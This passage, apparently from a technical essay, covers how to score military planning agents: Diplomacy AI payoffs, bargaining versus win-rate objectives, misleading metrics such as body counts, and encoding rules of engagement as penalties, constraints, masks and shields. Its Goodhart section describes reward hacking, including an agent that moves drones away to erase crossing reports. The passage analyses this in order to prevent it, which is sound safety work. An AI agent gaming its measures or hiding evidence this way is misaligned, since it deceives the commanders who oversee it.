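| 14 | 25% | 41% | 55% |
| 10 | 25% | 29% | 28% |
| 7 | 25% | 21% | 14% |
| 3 | 25% | 9% | 3% |

Under an equal split, the leader gains when the smallest power is eliminated, no matter who takes its centres. Under sum-of-squares scoring, the leader's share would fall from 55% to 47% if the second-largest power took all three of those centres.

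All these scoring rules divide a fixed total, so Diplomacy is formally zero-sum across the seven players, although any two of them can gain together at the others' expense. *Welfare Diplomacy (2023)* criticizes the usual scoring for being zero-sum and considers ending the game after a fixed number of turns and scoring each player by something like the square root of its number of centres.

The two formulas can lead to opposite decisions from the same military position. Suppose four powers hold 9, 9, 8 and 8 centres, and the two larger ones can fight at even odds, with the winner ending on 16 and the loser on 2. Sum-of-squares scoring gives each of the two larger powers 28% without the fight and an average of 34% with it, so both want to fight. Square-root scoring gives each 3.0 points without the fight and an average of 2.7 with it, so neither does.

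Paquette and colleagues trained an agent to imitate human players and then improved it by self-play. They averaged two rewards. One gave +1 for each centre gained and −1 for each centre lost. The other gave 34 points for a solo win, or divided them in proportion to centres after a draw. A centre taken from an ally earned as much as one taken from an enemy. After self-play, 5.3% of the agent's supports for other powers made the difference between success and failure, down from 10.2% for the imitation agent, though the two agents were about equally strong overall. The reward may have contributed to the decline, but Paquette and colleagues connect it to a known weakness of simple learning methods, which often fail to find cooperative strategies.

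Sum-of-squares scoring had already appeared in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search (2020)*, and Bakhtin and colleagues also used it. Their agent, Diplodocus, maximized

$$u - \lambda D$$

where *u* is the expected game score, *D* measures how far a policy departs from one trained to imitate people, and λ sets how much that departure costs. While planning, Diplodocus assumed that the other players might stay fairly close to human habits, but it used a small λ for its own moves. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, each game had one agent and six humans, so an average player would score about 14%. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 26% and 27%.

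DORA, the agent from *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch (2021)*, was trained by self-play without human data. It averaged 13% in the same tournament, although it had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version, France against Austria. Both agents had the same scoring rule, so the difference must come from their training and search. The margins of error were large, about 4 percentage points for each version of Diplodocus, but the result still suggests that a better payoff formula may not make up for a poor model of the other side.

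Sum-of-squares scoring remains in use. *DipLLM (2025)*, which tests a fine-tuned language model, reports this score along with how often the agent wins, holds the most centres, survives or loses everything. These studies mainly compare agents and training methods, so they give little direct evidence of how the same agent would behave under another scoring rule.

### What a bargaining payoff has to include

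The score for a settlement needs to depend on its terms. "Red withdraws behind the river for a year" and "Red keeps the town" are both settlements, and an agent that gets the same score for either will take whichever is easier to get. In Payne's crisis games between language models, no terms could leave both leaders better off.

The designer must also decide whose costs count. Fearon's model treats the state as a single actor and sets aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. An agent that ignores casualties puts its government in the position of those leaders. The model should also include Red's costs, because they determine which offers Red will accept. But Blue normally shouldn't count Red's costs as its own gain, as it does when it earns victory points for destroying Red's units. In the numerical example, crediting Blue with Red's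 cost of 0.15 raises the value of war to Blue from 0.50 to 0.65. If Red's agent does the same with Blue's cost, war is worth 0.35 to Red. The two values then total 1, so the bargaining range shrinks to a single point.

A state's conduct in one dispute affects later ones because other governments remember it. Fearon notes that a state may fight a war it expects to lose to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. Coercion also depends on restraint, because if Blue bombs Red after Red has complied, Red has less reason to comply next time. An agent whose episode ends with the settlement does not account for either effect. Adding a reputation term to the reward can correct this, but almost any fight looks worthwhile if the term is large enough, and no one can observe its true size.

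Finally, the agent needs a model of what Red wants. Researchers working on the game Diplomacy could learn how people play from a huge archive of games with the same map and rules. Ministries have no comparable archive of border crises, so their analysts have to work from a few past cases, intelligence reports and their own judgement.

### When a win rate is the better choice

Many tactical problems are close to zero-sum. Fearon himself mentions the "strongly zero-sum aspect of military engagements" when he explains why states conceal their war plans. A crew trying to stop a missile has nothing to bargain over, so a win rate is probably good enough for an agent that plans only the interception.

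A minimax strategy also protects against an enemy whose aims Blue has misjudged. An agent that believes war would cost Red 0.15 may demand 0.74 of the prize and expect Red to agree. If the true cost is 0.02, Red rejects the demand and war follows. Red might also be negotiating only to gain time for another brigade to arrive, and an agent that assumes the worst would at least prepare for that.

The American bombing of North Vietnam that began in 1965 shows how badly such judgements can go. Planners hoped that the threat of more damage would make Hanoi stop supporting the war in the South, but more than three years of bombing failed to do so. Schelling had advised a senior Pentagon official on strategy. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* presumes that his theories influenced that official's expectations, though the extent of Schelling's involvement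 remains unclear.

This is a serious objection to bargaining payoffs, but a zero-sum payoff is also a guess about the enemy. It assumes that Red values every outcome at exactly the negative of Blue's value, so a war that ruins both countries would count as a good outcome for Red. The minimax guarantee covers only the payoff that the designer wrote down, so if that payoff omits Blue's losses from the war, the guarantee does not limit them.

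Designers can define Blue's payoff separately from their assumptions about Red. The payoff can include settlements and costs, and the agent can plan cautiously against several possible versions of Red, some eager for a deal and some not. Assuming the worst Red in every case would be too cautious, because that Red rejects every offer and the agent would have no reason to make one. For a whole operation, this approach seems a better starting point than a win rate, which suits the engagements within the operation.

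### The river crossing with a bargaining payoff

Blue's staff can now score its four plans this way. The calculation assumes that the governments will settle on a division equal to their chances in a wider war. Blue's share is 0.6 if it still holds the river and 0.4 if Red has crossed. Escalation ends the talks and starts that war, which lowers Blue's payoff by 0.10 and Red's by 0.15. If *h* is the chance of holding and *e* the chance of escalation, and the two events are independent, Blue's expected payoff is 0.4 + 0.2*h* − 0.10*e* and Red's is 0.6 − 0.2*h* − 0.15*e*. These payoffs do not yet include casualties from the plans themselves.

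| Plan | Chance of holding | Blue's payoff | Red's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: strike the assembly area in a town | 0.90 | 0.560 | 0.390 |
| B: drop the bridges and hold the bank | 0.85 | 0.565 | 0.423 |
| C: hold with troops only | 0.70 | 0.537 | 0.456 |
| D: strike headquarters and air defences across the border | 0.92 | 0.544 | 0.356 |

An agent that maximized the chance of holding would choose plan D. Under the bargaining payoff, D ranks third for Blue and last for Red. B ranks first for Blue and is better for Red than A or D.

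But B leads A by only 0.005, and the lead depends on what a wider war would cost Blue. A comes first if that cost is between 0.02 and about 0.067 instead of 0.10, and D comes first if it is below 0.02. At zero, the ranking is the same as for the win rate. Red's cost doesn't affect Blue's column, but only because the staff fixed the chances of escalation in advance. A Red government with a lower cost of war would probably escalate more readily. If every chance of escalation doubled, B's lead over A would grow to 0.02.

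## Choosing measures of progress that do not mislead the agent

Early in the Second World War, air attacks damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. Britain put anti-aircraft guns on some of them, but other units also needed the guns. The ships' gunners shot down the attacking plane in only about 4% of attacks, and by that measure the guns were hardly worth installing. After nearly a year of argument, analysts settled the matter by asking whether a ship was safer when its guns fired. In low-level attacks, the gunfire spoiled the bombers' aim and cut the ship's chance of sinking by more than half. Philip Morse and George Kimball describe the case in *Methods of Operations Research* (1951), an early textbook on the scientific study of military operations.

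The guns may have helped a little less than that. The analysts compared ships that fired with ships that had no guns or did not use them. A ship caught by surprise would fall into the second group and would probably have suffered more hits anyway. But the guns were there to protect ships, so the analysts were at least measuring the right thing.

Blue's staff has a similar problem at the river. The bargaining payoff depends on the chances of holding and of escalation, which nobody can observe while the operation runs. The staff can observe crossings, casualties and meetings between the delegations, and has to decide which of these the agent should pursue.

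### Performance and effectiveness

A *measure of performance* indicates whether a force has carried out its tasks, and a *measure of effectiveness* indicates whether the situation is moving toward the end state. For the merchant ships, the number of trained gun crews is a measure of performance, and the share of attacked ships that survive is a measure of effectiveness. The number of aircraft shot down is harder to classify. It could be a measure of effectiveness for a fighter squadron ordered to wear down the enemy's air force, but the ships' guns were there to protect the ships.

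American doctrine has varied in how much space it gives the distinction between measures of performance and measures of effectiveness. The U.S. Air Force's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Operation Assessment* (2020) dropped its detailed discussion of the two terms because both are types of indicator. The April 2026 edition (ALSSA, 2026) has a new appendix on them. In practice, assessments tend to favor measures of performance because a force always knows what it did. *Military Assessment Fundamentals* (Moten, 2025) describes traditional methods as focused largely on performance.

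A measure of effectiveness can still mislead if it leaves out cost. During the U-boat war, 590 merchant ships received nets that should have stopped about 44% of the torpedoes fired at them. Ten ships had their nets out when torpedoes struck, and Morse and Kimball estimate that the nets saved the equivalent of three and a half ships with their cargoes. The nets did protect ships, but they cost about twice as much as the ships and cargoes they saved, even before maintenance.

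### How the score changes the plan

Even measures that look interchangeable can lead to different plans. In 1978, Taylor and Brown, in *An Examination of the Effects of the Criterion Functional on Optimal Fire-Support*, worked out the best use of artillery in one small attack under four different scores. Two infantry units advance for a fixed time on two separate enemy positions. The defenders shoot at them, and the attackers' artillery can fire on either position or on both. The losses follow Lanchester-type equations, a standard family of combat models:

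$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -a_i y_i \qquad \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -\phi_i c_i y_i$$

Here *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the numbers of attackers and defenders left at position *i*, *a*ᵢ is the rate at which one defender kills attackers, *c*ᵢ is the effectiveness of the artillery there, and φᵢ is the share of the guns firing on that position.

The first score is a weighted sum of the force ratios, *x*₁/*y*₁ and *x*₂/*y*₂, at the end of the advance. The other three compare the total value of the two sides' forces, using the difference between survivors, the ratio of survivors or the ratio of losses. The best plan under the first score always keeps every gun on one position for the whole advance, while the best plan under the others may divide the fire between the two positions.

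A numerical example shows the difference. It uses Taylor and Brown's figures for the weapons and a 30-minute advance, with invented starting strengths of 200 attackers and 100 defenders at each position. If each defender counts in proportion to how fast it kills attackers, all three scores based on totals give the same plan. The guns fire only on position 1 for about eight minutes, then put 45% of their fire there and 55% on position 2.

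| Result after 30 minutes | All guns on position 1 | Guns divided |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers left, out of 400 | 327 | 330 |
| Defenders left, out of 200 | 117 | 89 |
| Sum of the two force ratios | 12.0 | 7.9 |

Concentrating the guns leaves 17 defenders at one position and all 100 at the other, which suits a commander who wants to break through at one point. Dividing the fire wears down the whole defence. An engineer who chooses the force ratio as the measure of progress because it is familiar may not realise that it favours the breakthrough.

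Smaller changes in the formula can also change the best plan. When the attacker values one enemy unit out of proportion to the damage it does, the best plan ends with all guns firing on that unit. In one of Taylor and Brown's examples, this last phase lasts about 8 minutes if the score is the difference between survivors and about 11 if it is their ratio. Their model assumes that the attacker knows the enemy's strength exactly. They also point out that concentrated fire reveals where the attack is coming, which would make the first plan less attractive in a real battle.

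### Effects-based operations

David Deptula, an American air force officer who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, became the best-known advocate of *effects-based operations*. He argued that planners should start from the effect they want on the enemy and choose the force needed to produce it. This is a good argument against measuring progress by counting destroyed targets, because a command post that its crew has abandoned is as useless to the enemy as one in ruins, and driving the crew out may take fewer bombs.

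US Joint Forces Command later developed much more ambitious effects-based methods, which mapped an enemy country as a set of connected systems so that a staff could trace how a strike on one part would affect the others and measure the result. James Mattis, the Marine general who took over the command, ended this work in August 2008. His *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* accepts effects-based thinking for "closed systems" such as power grids and railways, where analysts can measure what a strike does. He rejects it for societies and political leaderships because enemies have free will and no headquarters can obtain the knowledge needed to trace effects through such systems.

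Mattis's main example is Israel's war against Hezbollah in 2006. Thousands of Israeli officers could not understand the effects-based language in their orders, and some of the doctrine's supporters believed that precise air strikes could immobilize the enemy with almost no ground troops. Mattis acknowledges that the Israeli army performed poorly for several reasons, so the case does not show how much harm the doctrine did by itself.

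Small Wars Journal's *And the EBO beat (debate) goes on* (2008) collects several replies. The air force colonels Paul Carpenter and William Andrews credit the effects-based approach with the success of the air campaigns of 1991 and 1999. They argue that Joint Forces Command had spoiled a useful idea by tying it to computer models and promising a predictability it could not deliver. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) likewise blames the way the concept was applied. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It*, airmen suggest that the approach might have helped in Iraq by making planners first state the outcome they wanted. The American commander there had planned only for the main combat phase. The retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, by contrast, saw nothing in the concept worth saving. One reader objected that its supporters credit it with every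 success and blame every failure on poor application.

That objection weakens the claim that combat has proved the concept, but it still makes sense to start by asking what outcome is desired. According to Mattis, doctrine kept the study of the enemy's society, the analysis of key points in a target system, and regular assessment of progress. The measurement scheme also survived. In *Why Operations Assessments Fail*, Schroden (2011) notes that the Army's 2010 operations manual replaced the "desired effects" of older schemes with "desired conditions" and changed little else.

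This old dispute matters for planning agents because a simulator is a closed system. If its programmers made a Red brigade retreat after losing 30% of its vehicles, the agent can trace that effect perfectly and will learn to rely on it, even though a real brigade may stay. Even a plausible physical effect can fail to appear. The US Navy introduced an electric torpedo that left no wake, expecting it to make counterattacks harder for enemy escorts. Analysts found no link between the type of torpedo and the counterattacks when submarines attacked merchant convoys. They estimated that using only the slower electric torpedo in 1944 would have let about 100 more merchant ships escape, probably without saving any submarines.

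### Body counts in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam had no steadily moving front line to show their progress, so they counted enemy dead. In theory, North Vietnam and the Viet Cong would eventually lose soldiers faster than they could replace them. According to History News Network, pressure from civilian and military superiors to report progress led field officers to substitute numbers for a fuller understanding of the war.

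The body count was easy to inflate, since a unit could report dead civilians as enemy soldiers. In Operation Speedy Express, in 1968 and 1969, an American division reported almost 11,000 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons. The Army's inspector general later estimated that between 5,000 and 7,000 of the dead were civilians. An agent rewarded for the reported count would have learned to favor the division's methods.

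Even an honest count of enemy dead would have misled commanders. The North Vietnamese could limit their losses by choosing when to fight, and their government was willing to accept far more deaths than American planners expected. In *Military Metrics*, Kapstein recalls a congressional group that doubted in 1974 whether Hanoi could endure such lopsided losses much longer. Saigon fell within nine months of the group's report.

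### Assessment in Afghanistan

In Afghanistan, staffs collected many more kinds of data and combined them into ratings. Downes-Martin (2011) spent six weeks there advising a Marine commander and reported what he saw in *Operations Assessment in Afghanistan Is Broken*. He found that some staffs collected whatever they could think of, while others left out anything hard to collect, without first asking whether it mattered. At one meeting, a participant proposed measuring child mortality. When asked how this supported the campaign, the participant replied that Afghan families care about their children. No officer present could explain how child mortality did or did not relate to their objectives.

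Many staffs coded conditions from 1 to 5 and averaged the codes. A code of 4 is better than a code of 2, but not necessarily twice as good, so the average has no clear meaning. Downes-Martin points out that a major (grade 4) and a captain (grade 3) do not add up to a brigadier general (grade 7). Averages also hid problems. One report described the Afghan police as "nearly 100 percent filled" when they had too many patrolmen and far too few officers. A district split evenly between supporters of the government and supporters of the insurgency could appear neutral.

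District polls were noisy, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so Downes-Martin advises against claiming a trend until a figure has moved by about 20 points, although the usual formula for two independent polls gives about 14. One staff's dashboard had no option for "unknown", only "improving", "static" and "declining". If nothing has changed in a district, a second poll will still show a rise of five points or more about one time in four. An agent rewarded for each such rise will sometimes credit its latest action with a success that did not happen.

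Schroden criticizes the Army's official framework for averaging numbers in different units using arbitrary weights. Adding up actions and their effects also assumes that they are independent, which is unlikely in a military campaign. For example, raiding a village would change the effect of building a school next to it. He recommends that the military stop doing assessments until it has fixed its doctrine and training.

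Simple counts of activity did no better. An article in War on the Rocks lists figures that the special operations command reported from Afghanistan, including 1,000 air assaults in 2006, 600 Taliban leaders killed or captured in 2010, and nearly 11,000 local police trained by 2012. The article concludes that the numbers of operations and dead fighters had little to do with strategic success.

The critics want assessments to rely more on judgement and less on calculation. Schroden and Downes-Martin favour written explanations that combine numbers with professional opinion, and *Embracing the Fog of War* (Connable, 2012) proposes replacing centralized, quantitative assessment with "contextual assessment". Downes-Martin argues that nobody had a tested theory linking the measures to the outcome. Afghanistan had about 400 districts with plenty of data, but none had yet succeeded or failed, so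 there were no outcomes to test a theory against.

This advice is hard to follow for an agent that learns from rewards, because the reward has to be a number. A language model can interpret a written assessment, but somebody still has to check the result. The critics were also writing about counterinsurgency, where success depends heavily on what civilians decide. Whether a force has held a river for 72 hours is easier to measure than that. Predicting whether Red's delegation will keep talking is much closer to the problem in Afghanistan.

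### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave *Goodhart's law* its familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, the number of enemy vehicles destroyed may be a fair sign that an enemy attack is failing, as long as nobody is trying to destroy vehicles for their own sake. Once that number becomes the target, commanders strike parked trucks and the enemy puts out decoys.

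An agent is more likely than a military staff to choose a plan that exploits a fault in the measure of progress, because it compares many more plans. Suppose one in a thousand possible plans exploits such a fault and outscores every sound plan. A staff that draws up four plans at random has a 0.4% chance of including one of these faulty plans. An agent that examines 10,000 has a chance of more than 99.99%, and it will choose a faulty plan because it scores highest. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this reward hacking.

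More search does not always make things worse. Write the measured score as

$$M = V + E$$

where *V* is the plan's true value and *E* is the error. If both vary independently across plans, following normal distributions with the same spread, then on average half of the winning plan's lead over a typical plan is error. This is true for four plans or 10,000, but the lead itself grows with the number of plans, so a longer search still finds better ones. The danger comes from rare, large errors like the one-in-a-thousand fault. A measure that is accurate on average can still have them, and testing it on a few ordinary plans will probably miss them.

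A staff also knows what the measure is for, so an officer who sees that a plan scores well only because ambulances were counted as enemy vehicles will usually reject it. Schroden reports that commanders who find assessments useless stop paying attention to them. That is bad for assessment, but it limits the damage a poor measure can do. A trained agent will not reject or ignore a poor measure unless its designers build in a way for it to do so.

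The enemy makes the problem worse by adapting. Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, observe that game-playing programs reach superhuman strength by exploiting regularities, and that nature and the adversary disrupt these regularities in military tasks. A language model that writes four plans and picks one searches far less than a reinforcement-learning agent that fights a million simulated battles. The language model may also recognize an absurd plan, but it still plans for the measure in its instructions, so that measure's ordinary faults still affect its choice.

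### The river crossing scored by vehicles destroyed

Blue's staff could easily score the four invented plans by subtracting Blue deaths from the number of Red vehicles destroyed. Drones can film burning vehicles within minutes, and every unit already reports its dead.

| Plan | Vehicles minus Blue deaths | Civilian deaths | Chance of holding | Chance that *S* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strike the assembly area in a town | 56 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
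| B: drop the bridges and hold the bank | 7 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| C: hold with troops only | 5 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| D: strike headquarters and air defences across the border | 40 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.55 |

The agent picks plan A, which kills the most civilians and is not the most likely to hold the river. Plan B has the best chance of passing the commander's success test, *S*, but scores 49 points less because the score counts vehicles and not bridges.

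A staff officer could have checked this measure and found it reasonable, because across the four plans the number of vehicles destroyed has a correlation of about +0.58 with the chance of holding the river. Its correlation with the chance of passing the success test, however, is about −0.45. Four plans are far too few to support statistical conclusions, but they show how a measure can rise with the chance of meeting a military goal while the chance of achieving the purpose behind that goal falls.

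Subtracting civilian deaths as well, one for one, changes the scores to 16 for A, 2 for B, 4 for C and 30 for D. The agent therefore switches to plan D, which has a 40% chance of escalation, and plan B drops to last place. Counting civilian deaths makes the measure fairer to the town, but it still leaves out the talks.

### Choosing the measures

Blue's staff should first decide whether to reward an output, such as vehicles destroyed, or an outcome, such as Red not crossing the river while the talks continue. Downes-Martin accepts outputs as substitutes for outcomes in small units, where physics and long experience connect an action to its effect and the result appears within seconds or days. An agent that aims guns at approaching boats can therefore earn points for hits. The agent that chooses between plans A and D should be scored on the outcome, even though it learns only once, at hour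 72, whether it succeeded.

Waiting that long is a problem for the commander, who needs warning before a crossing begins. A *lagging* measure records what has already happened, such as a Red company standing on Blue's bank. A *leading* measure changes earlier, such as the number of bridging trucks near the river. Downes-Martin wants every assessment to forecast whether the end state would last if operations stopped on a given date, which requires leading measures. But leading measures depend on a theory of what Red will do next, and Red can exploit them. If the agent earns points for destroying bridging trucks, Red can park a few in the town as bait. The staff could keep the trucks out of the reward and use their number to alert the commander when a decision is needed.

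A single number is easy to optimize, but it can hide a failure behind a success, as the police staffing figure did. Using several measures makes failures harder to hide, unless the staff averages them into one number without justifying the weights. It also helps to keep at least one relevant measure out of the agent's objective and use it as a check. In Operation Speedy Express, the number of captured weapons served as a check because officers had no reason to inflate it, and it was inconsistent with the body count. If Blue's agent reports 60 destroyed vehicles while the Red brigade's radio traffic stays normal, the staff should verify the losses by examining the wreckage.

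Who collects the data matters most when careers depend on the result. CNA's *Are We Winning* reports that some commanders selected metrics to support the message they wanted to send to their superiors and the public. An agent that controls the sensors may have a similar opportunity, since moving a drone away from a crossing site removes reports of crossings. Blue therefore needs sources that neither the agent nor the units it directs can influence. The foreign ministry can report whether the delegations met, and the town's hospital can report civilian casualties. These reports will arrive later than the drone footage, so the staff should wait for them before giving the final score.

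## Setting rules of engagement and escalation limits

The measures that Blue's staff has chosen define its planning agent's goals, but none of them would stop the agent from bombing Red's headquarters across the border if that plan had the best score. A human planner would check the rules of engagement before considering the strike. The staff has to give the agent the same rules, and some ways of writing them would let the agent break a rule for a high enough score.

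### What the rules contain

Rules of engagement mix law with policy. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for American military lawyers, describes the standing US rules, which took effect on 13 June 2005. They cover the inherent right of self-defence and the use of force to accomplish a mission. Commanders can add their own rules, for example to protect religious and cultural property. A Security Council resolution or the order that starts a mission can set further limits.

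Officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States drafted the international *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009). The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* is meant for war games as well as operations, so a staff can use the same terms to draft rules for a simulator and for a real force.

| Part of the rules | Invented example for the river | What the software needs |
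|---|---|---|
| Status | Blue may attack the Red brigade on sight | A list of hostile units and a way to recognize them |
| Hostile act | Blue may fire on anyone who fires on it | A reliable report of who fired |
| Hostile intent | Blue may fire on a unit that is about to attack | A judgement about what the unit will do next |
| Self-defence | Every unit may defend itself | An exception to most of the other rules |
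| Weapons | No cluster munitions | A list of munitions |
| Areas | No strikes across the border or near the hospital | Coordinates |
| Release authority | Only the commander may order a bridge dropped | A named person and a way to ask |

The rules on weapons, areas and release authority are precise enough to code if the map is right. Status is easy to list but hard to recognize through a drone's camera. Hostile intent is the hardest to code because even allied soldiers disagree about it. According to Gaston (2017), most European countries base self-defence on their domestic law and read it narrowly, so their troops have less freedom to respond to an ambiguous threat. One British soldier said this meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". Rules on hostile acts and intent could have partly made up for the difference, but policy or tactical restrictions often made them unavailable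 in Afghanistan. An engineer who codes "hostile intent" has to pick one country's interpretation.

*Navigating the Minefield* (2025), a paper by a fellow of the US Army War College, recommends adapting existing rules of engagement to lethal autonomous weapons. For a planning agent, much of that work is choosing a mathematical form for each rule.

### Penalties and how a good score outbids them

The simplest form is a *penalty term*, a cost subtracted from the score when the agent breaks a rule or takes a risk. Blue's staff could score its plans with

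$$\text{Score} = V h - \text{Blue deaths} - \text{civilian deaths} - L e$$

where *h* and *e* are again the chances of holding the river and of escalation. *V* is the value of holding and *L* the penalty for escalation, both measured in deaths. Counting all deaths equally is a placeholder here, since weighing civilian harm against military advantage is a legal and moral question in its own right.

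| Plan | *V* = 100, *L* = 20 | *V* = 200, *L* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A: strike the assembly area in a town | 42 | 132 |
| B: drop the bridges and hold the bank | 71 | 156 |
| C: hold with troops only | 48 | 118 |
| D: strike headquarters and air defences across the border | 69 | 161 |

The agent chooses plan B when *V* is 100. If a minister says the river matters twice as much and the staff raises *V* to 200, the agent switches to plan D and accepts a 40% chance of escalation, even though the penalty *L* hasn't changed. To keep B ahead of D, the staff has to set *L* above 0.2*V* − 5.7, which is about 14 when *V* is 100 and 34 when *V* is 200. Every change to *V* therefore also changes the escalation policy unless somebody adjusts *L*.

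A *hard constraint* is a limit that a plan must meet however high it scores. If the staff excludes every plan whose chance of escalation exceeds 0.10, plans A and D are ruled out at any *V*, and B scores higher than C.

A large enough penalty usually gives the same result as a constraint when there are only a handful of plans, but it can fail. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, gives an example in which no penalty leads to the best permitted solution. Every penalty produces a solution that either breaks the limit or stays further inside it than necessary, which reduces performance.

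The same thing can happen at the river. Suppose *V* is 1,000 and the cap is 0.25. The best permitted plan is then A, which scores 856 before any penalty, compared with 837 for B and 905 for D, which the cap forbids. With a penalty instead of a cap, A beats B only if *L* is below 127 and beats D only if *L* is above 245, so no single penalty makes A the best plan. Few commanders would want plan A, with its 40 civilian deaths, but no penalty would select a more acceptable plan with the same scores either.

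### Limits on expected cost

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually write hard limits as a *constrained Markov decision process*. The agent receives a reward *r* at each step and, separately, a cost *c* whenever it does something the designer wants to limit. It must find the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

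Constrained reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward among the policies whose expected cost is at most *d*. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) recommends a cost of 1 whenever the restricted behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The limit is then a frequency, such as "in forbidden terrain at most 1% of the time", which a designer can set without knowing the scale of the rewards.

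The *Lagrangian method* finds such a policy by adjusting a penalty during training. The agent maximizes its reward minus λ times its cost, and after each round the program updates λ by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{measured cost} - d)\big)$$

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

In the river example, λ replaces *L*. With *V* at 200, a starting penalty of 20, a limit of 0.10 and η equal to 10, the agent first chooses plan D. Plan D's chance of escalation exceeds the limit by 0.30, so the penalty rises by 3 per round and reaches 35 after five rounds. The agent then prefers plan B. Plan B's chance of escalation is 0.05 below the limit, so the penalty falls by 0.5 per round until the agent prefers D again. The agent settles into choosing D in one round out of seven and B in the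 other six.

The average chance of escalation over those seven rounds is exactly 0.10, so the agent has met the limit. Better tuning would not remove the mixture because, as Roy and colleagues note, the best policy under a limit on expected cost can be random. Here, that policy picks plan D with probability 1/7. A government that accepted a 10% risk of escalation probably did not mean to approve a cross-border strike one time in seven. To exclude plan D, the staff has to apply the limit to each plan separately.

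An average can also hide a single bad run. If the limit is an average of 25 unsafe steps per run, an agent can meet it with no unsafe steps in three runs and 100 in the fourth. Ray, Achiam and Amodei mention two stricter kinds of limit in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One caps the probability that a run has more than a set number of unsafe steps. The other caps the average number of unsafe steps in the worst runs, for example the worst 5%. Either could catch the fourth run, depending on the thresholds the designer sets.

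### Experiments with penalties and constraints

Ray and colleagues ran the best-known early comparison of constrained and unconstrained agents. They used simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released as *Safety Gym* (2019). In 18 environments, a robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards, fragile objects and moving obstacles. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step run. PPO and TRPO are two standard learning algorithms, and CPO is a version of TRPO that calculates a new penalty at each update. The table shows results as fractions of PPO's.

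| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with the Lagrangian method | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| TRPO with the Lagrangian method | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The Lagrangian method removed nearly all of the excess cost, but the agents lost between two thirds and three quarters of their reward. Constrained PPO earned almost no reward with a four-legged robot, which has to learn to walk first. The agents trained without a limit received no information about costs, so these results do not show that a constraint beats a well-chosen fixed penalty. Ray and colleagues instead argue for constraints because a designer has no way to check before training which penalty will produce the required level of safety.

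Roy and colleagues at the video-game company Ubisoft tested fixed penalties. Their agent had to reach a goal while it looked at a marker 90% of the time, stayed off lava 99% of the time and kept enough energy 99% of the time. They tried seven sizes for each penalty. When they enforced only the first two requirements, two of the 49 combinations gave an agent that obeyed both and did well at the task. With all three, none of the 343 combinations did.

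The Lagrangian method handled each of five requirements when Roy and colleagues imposed them one at a time. When they imposed all five together, the agent obeyed every rule but never learned to reach the goal. They solved this by adding a constraint that the agent reach the goal in 99% of its runs. The agents with five constraints trained for 10 million steps and those with fixed penalties for only 3 million, so shorter training may account for some of the failures in the penalty search. Even so, the failure of all 343 attempts in that search suggests that tuning several penalties by hand is a poor way to write rules of engagement, which contain far more than three limits.

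They also gave an agent an impossible rule, never to touch the ground. The weight on the penalty kept growing until the agent lost everything it had learned. Rescaling the weights so that they always added up to 1 kept training stable. A military staff could easily write an impossible rule by accident, for example by requiring that an operation in a town pose no risk to civilians.

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) shows how hard it is to judge a limit's effect from the final score. Its software agents defend a computer network and can restore infected machines, but each restoration uses part of a budget of 50.

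| Agent | Average score | Budget used (limit 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Restores a machine after every alert | −8,124 | 115 |
| Does nothing | −6,792 | 0 |
| Acts at random | −5,149 | 425 |

The study attributes the first agent's poor score to overspending, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the random agent spent almost four times as much and had the best score of the three. The study argues more convincingly that unconstrained learning agents discover powerful actions, such as restoration, without learning to respect the budget. Choosing an agent by the scores in this table alone would mean choosing the one with the worst record of staying within the limit.

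### Masks and shields

Many rules of engagement are absolute, and some depend on the order of events, such as "Do not fire first after the ceasefire signal." *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out that methods for limiting expected cost or risk are not designed to enforce logical rules like these. It expresses the agent's mission as a reward to maximize and the norms in a formal logic of obligation and permission.

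An *action mask* is the most direct way to enforce an absolute rule. Before each decision, the program removes forbidden actions from the list the agent can choose from. If a strike across the border is not on the list, the agent can't choose it, however high it would score.

However, a mask that checks only the current action may act too late. For example, a drone that needs ten minutes to turn back must not leave for the front five minutes before a ceasefire. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a *shield*, which also blocks actions that could make a later violation unavoidable.

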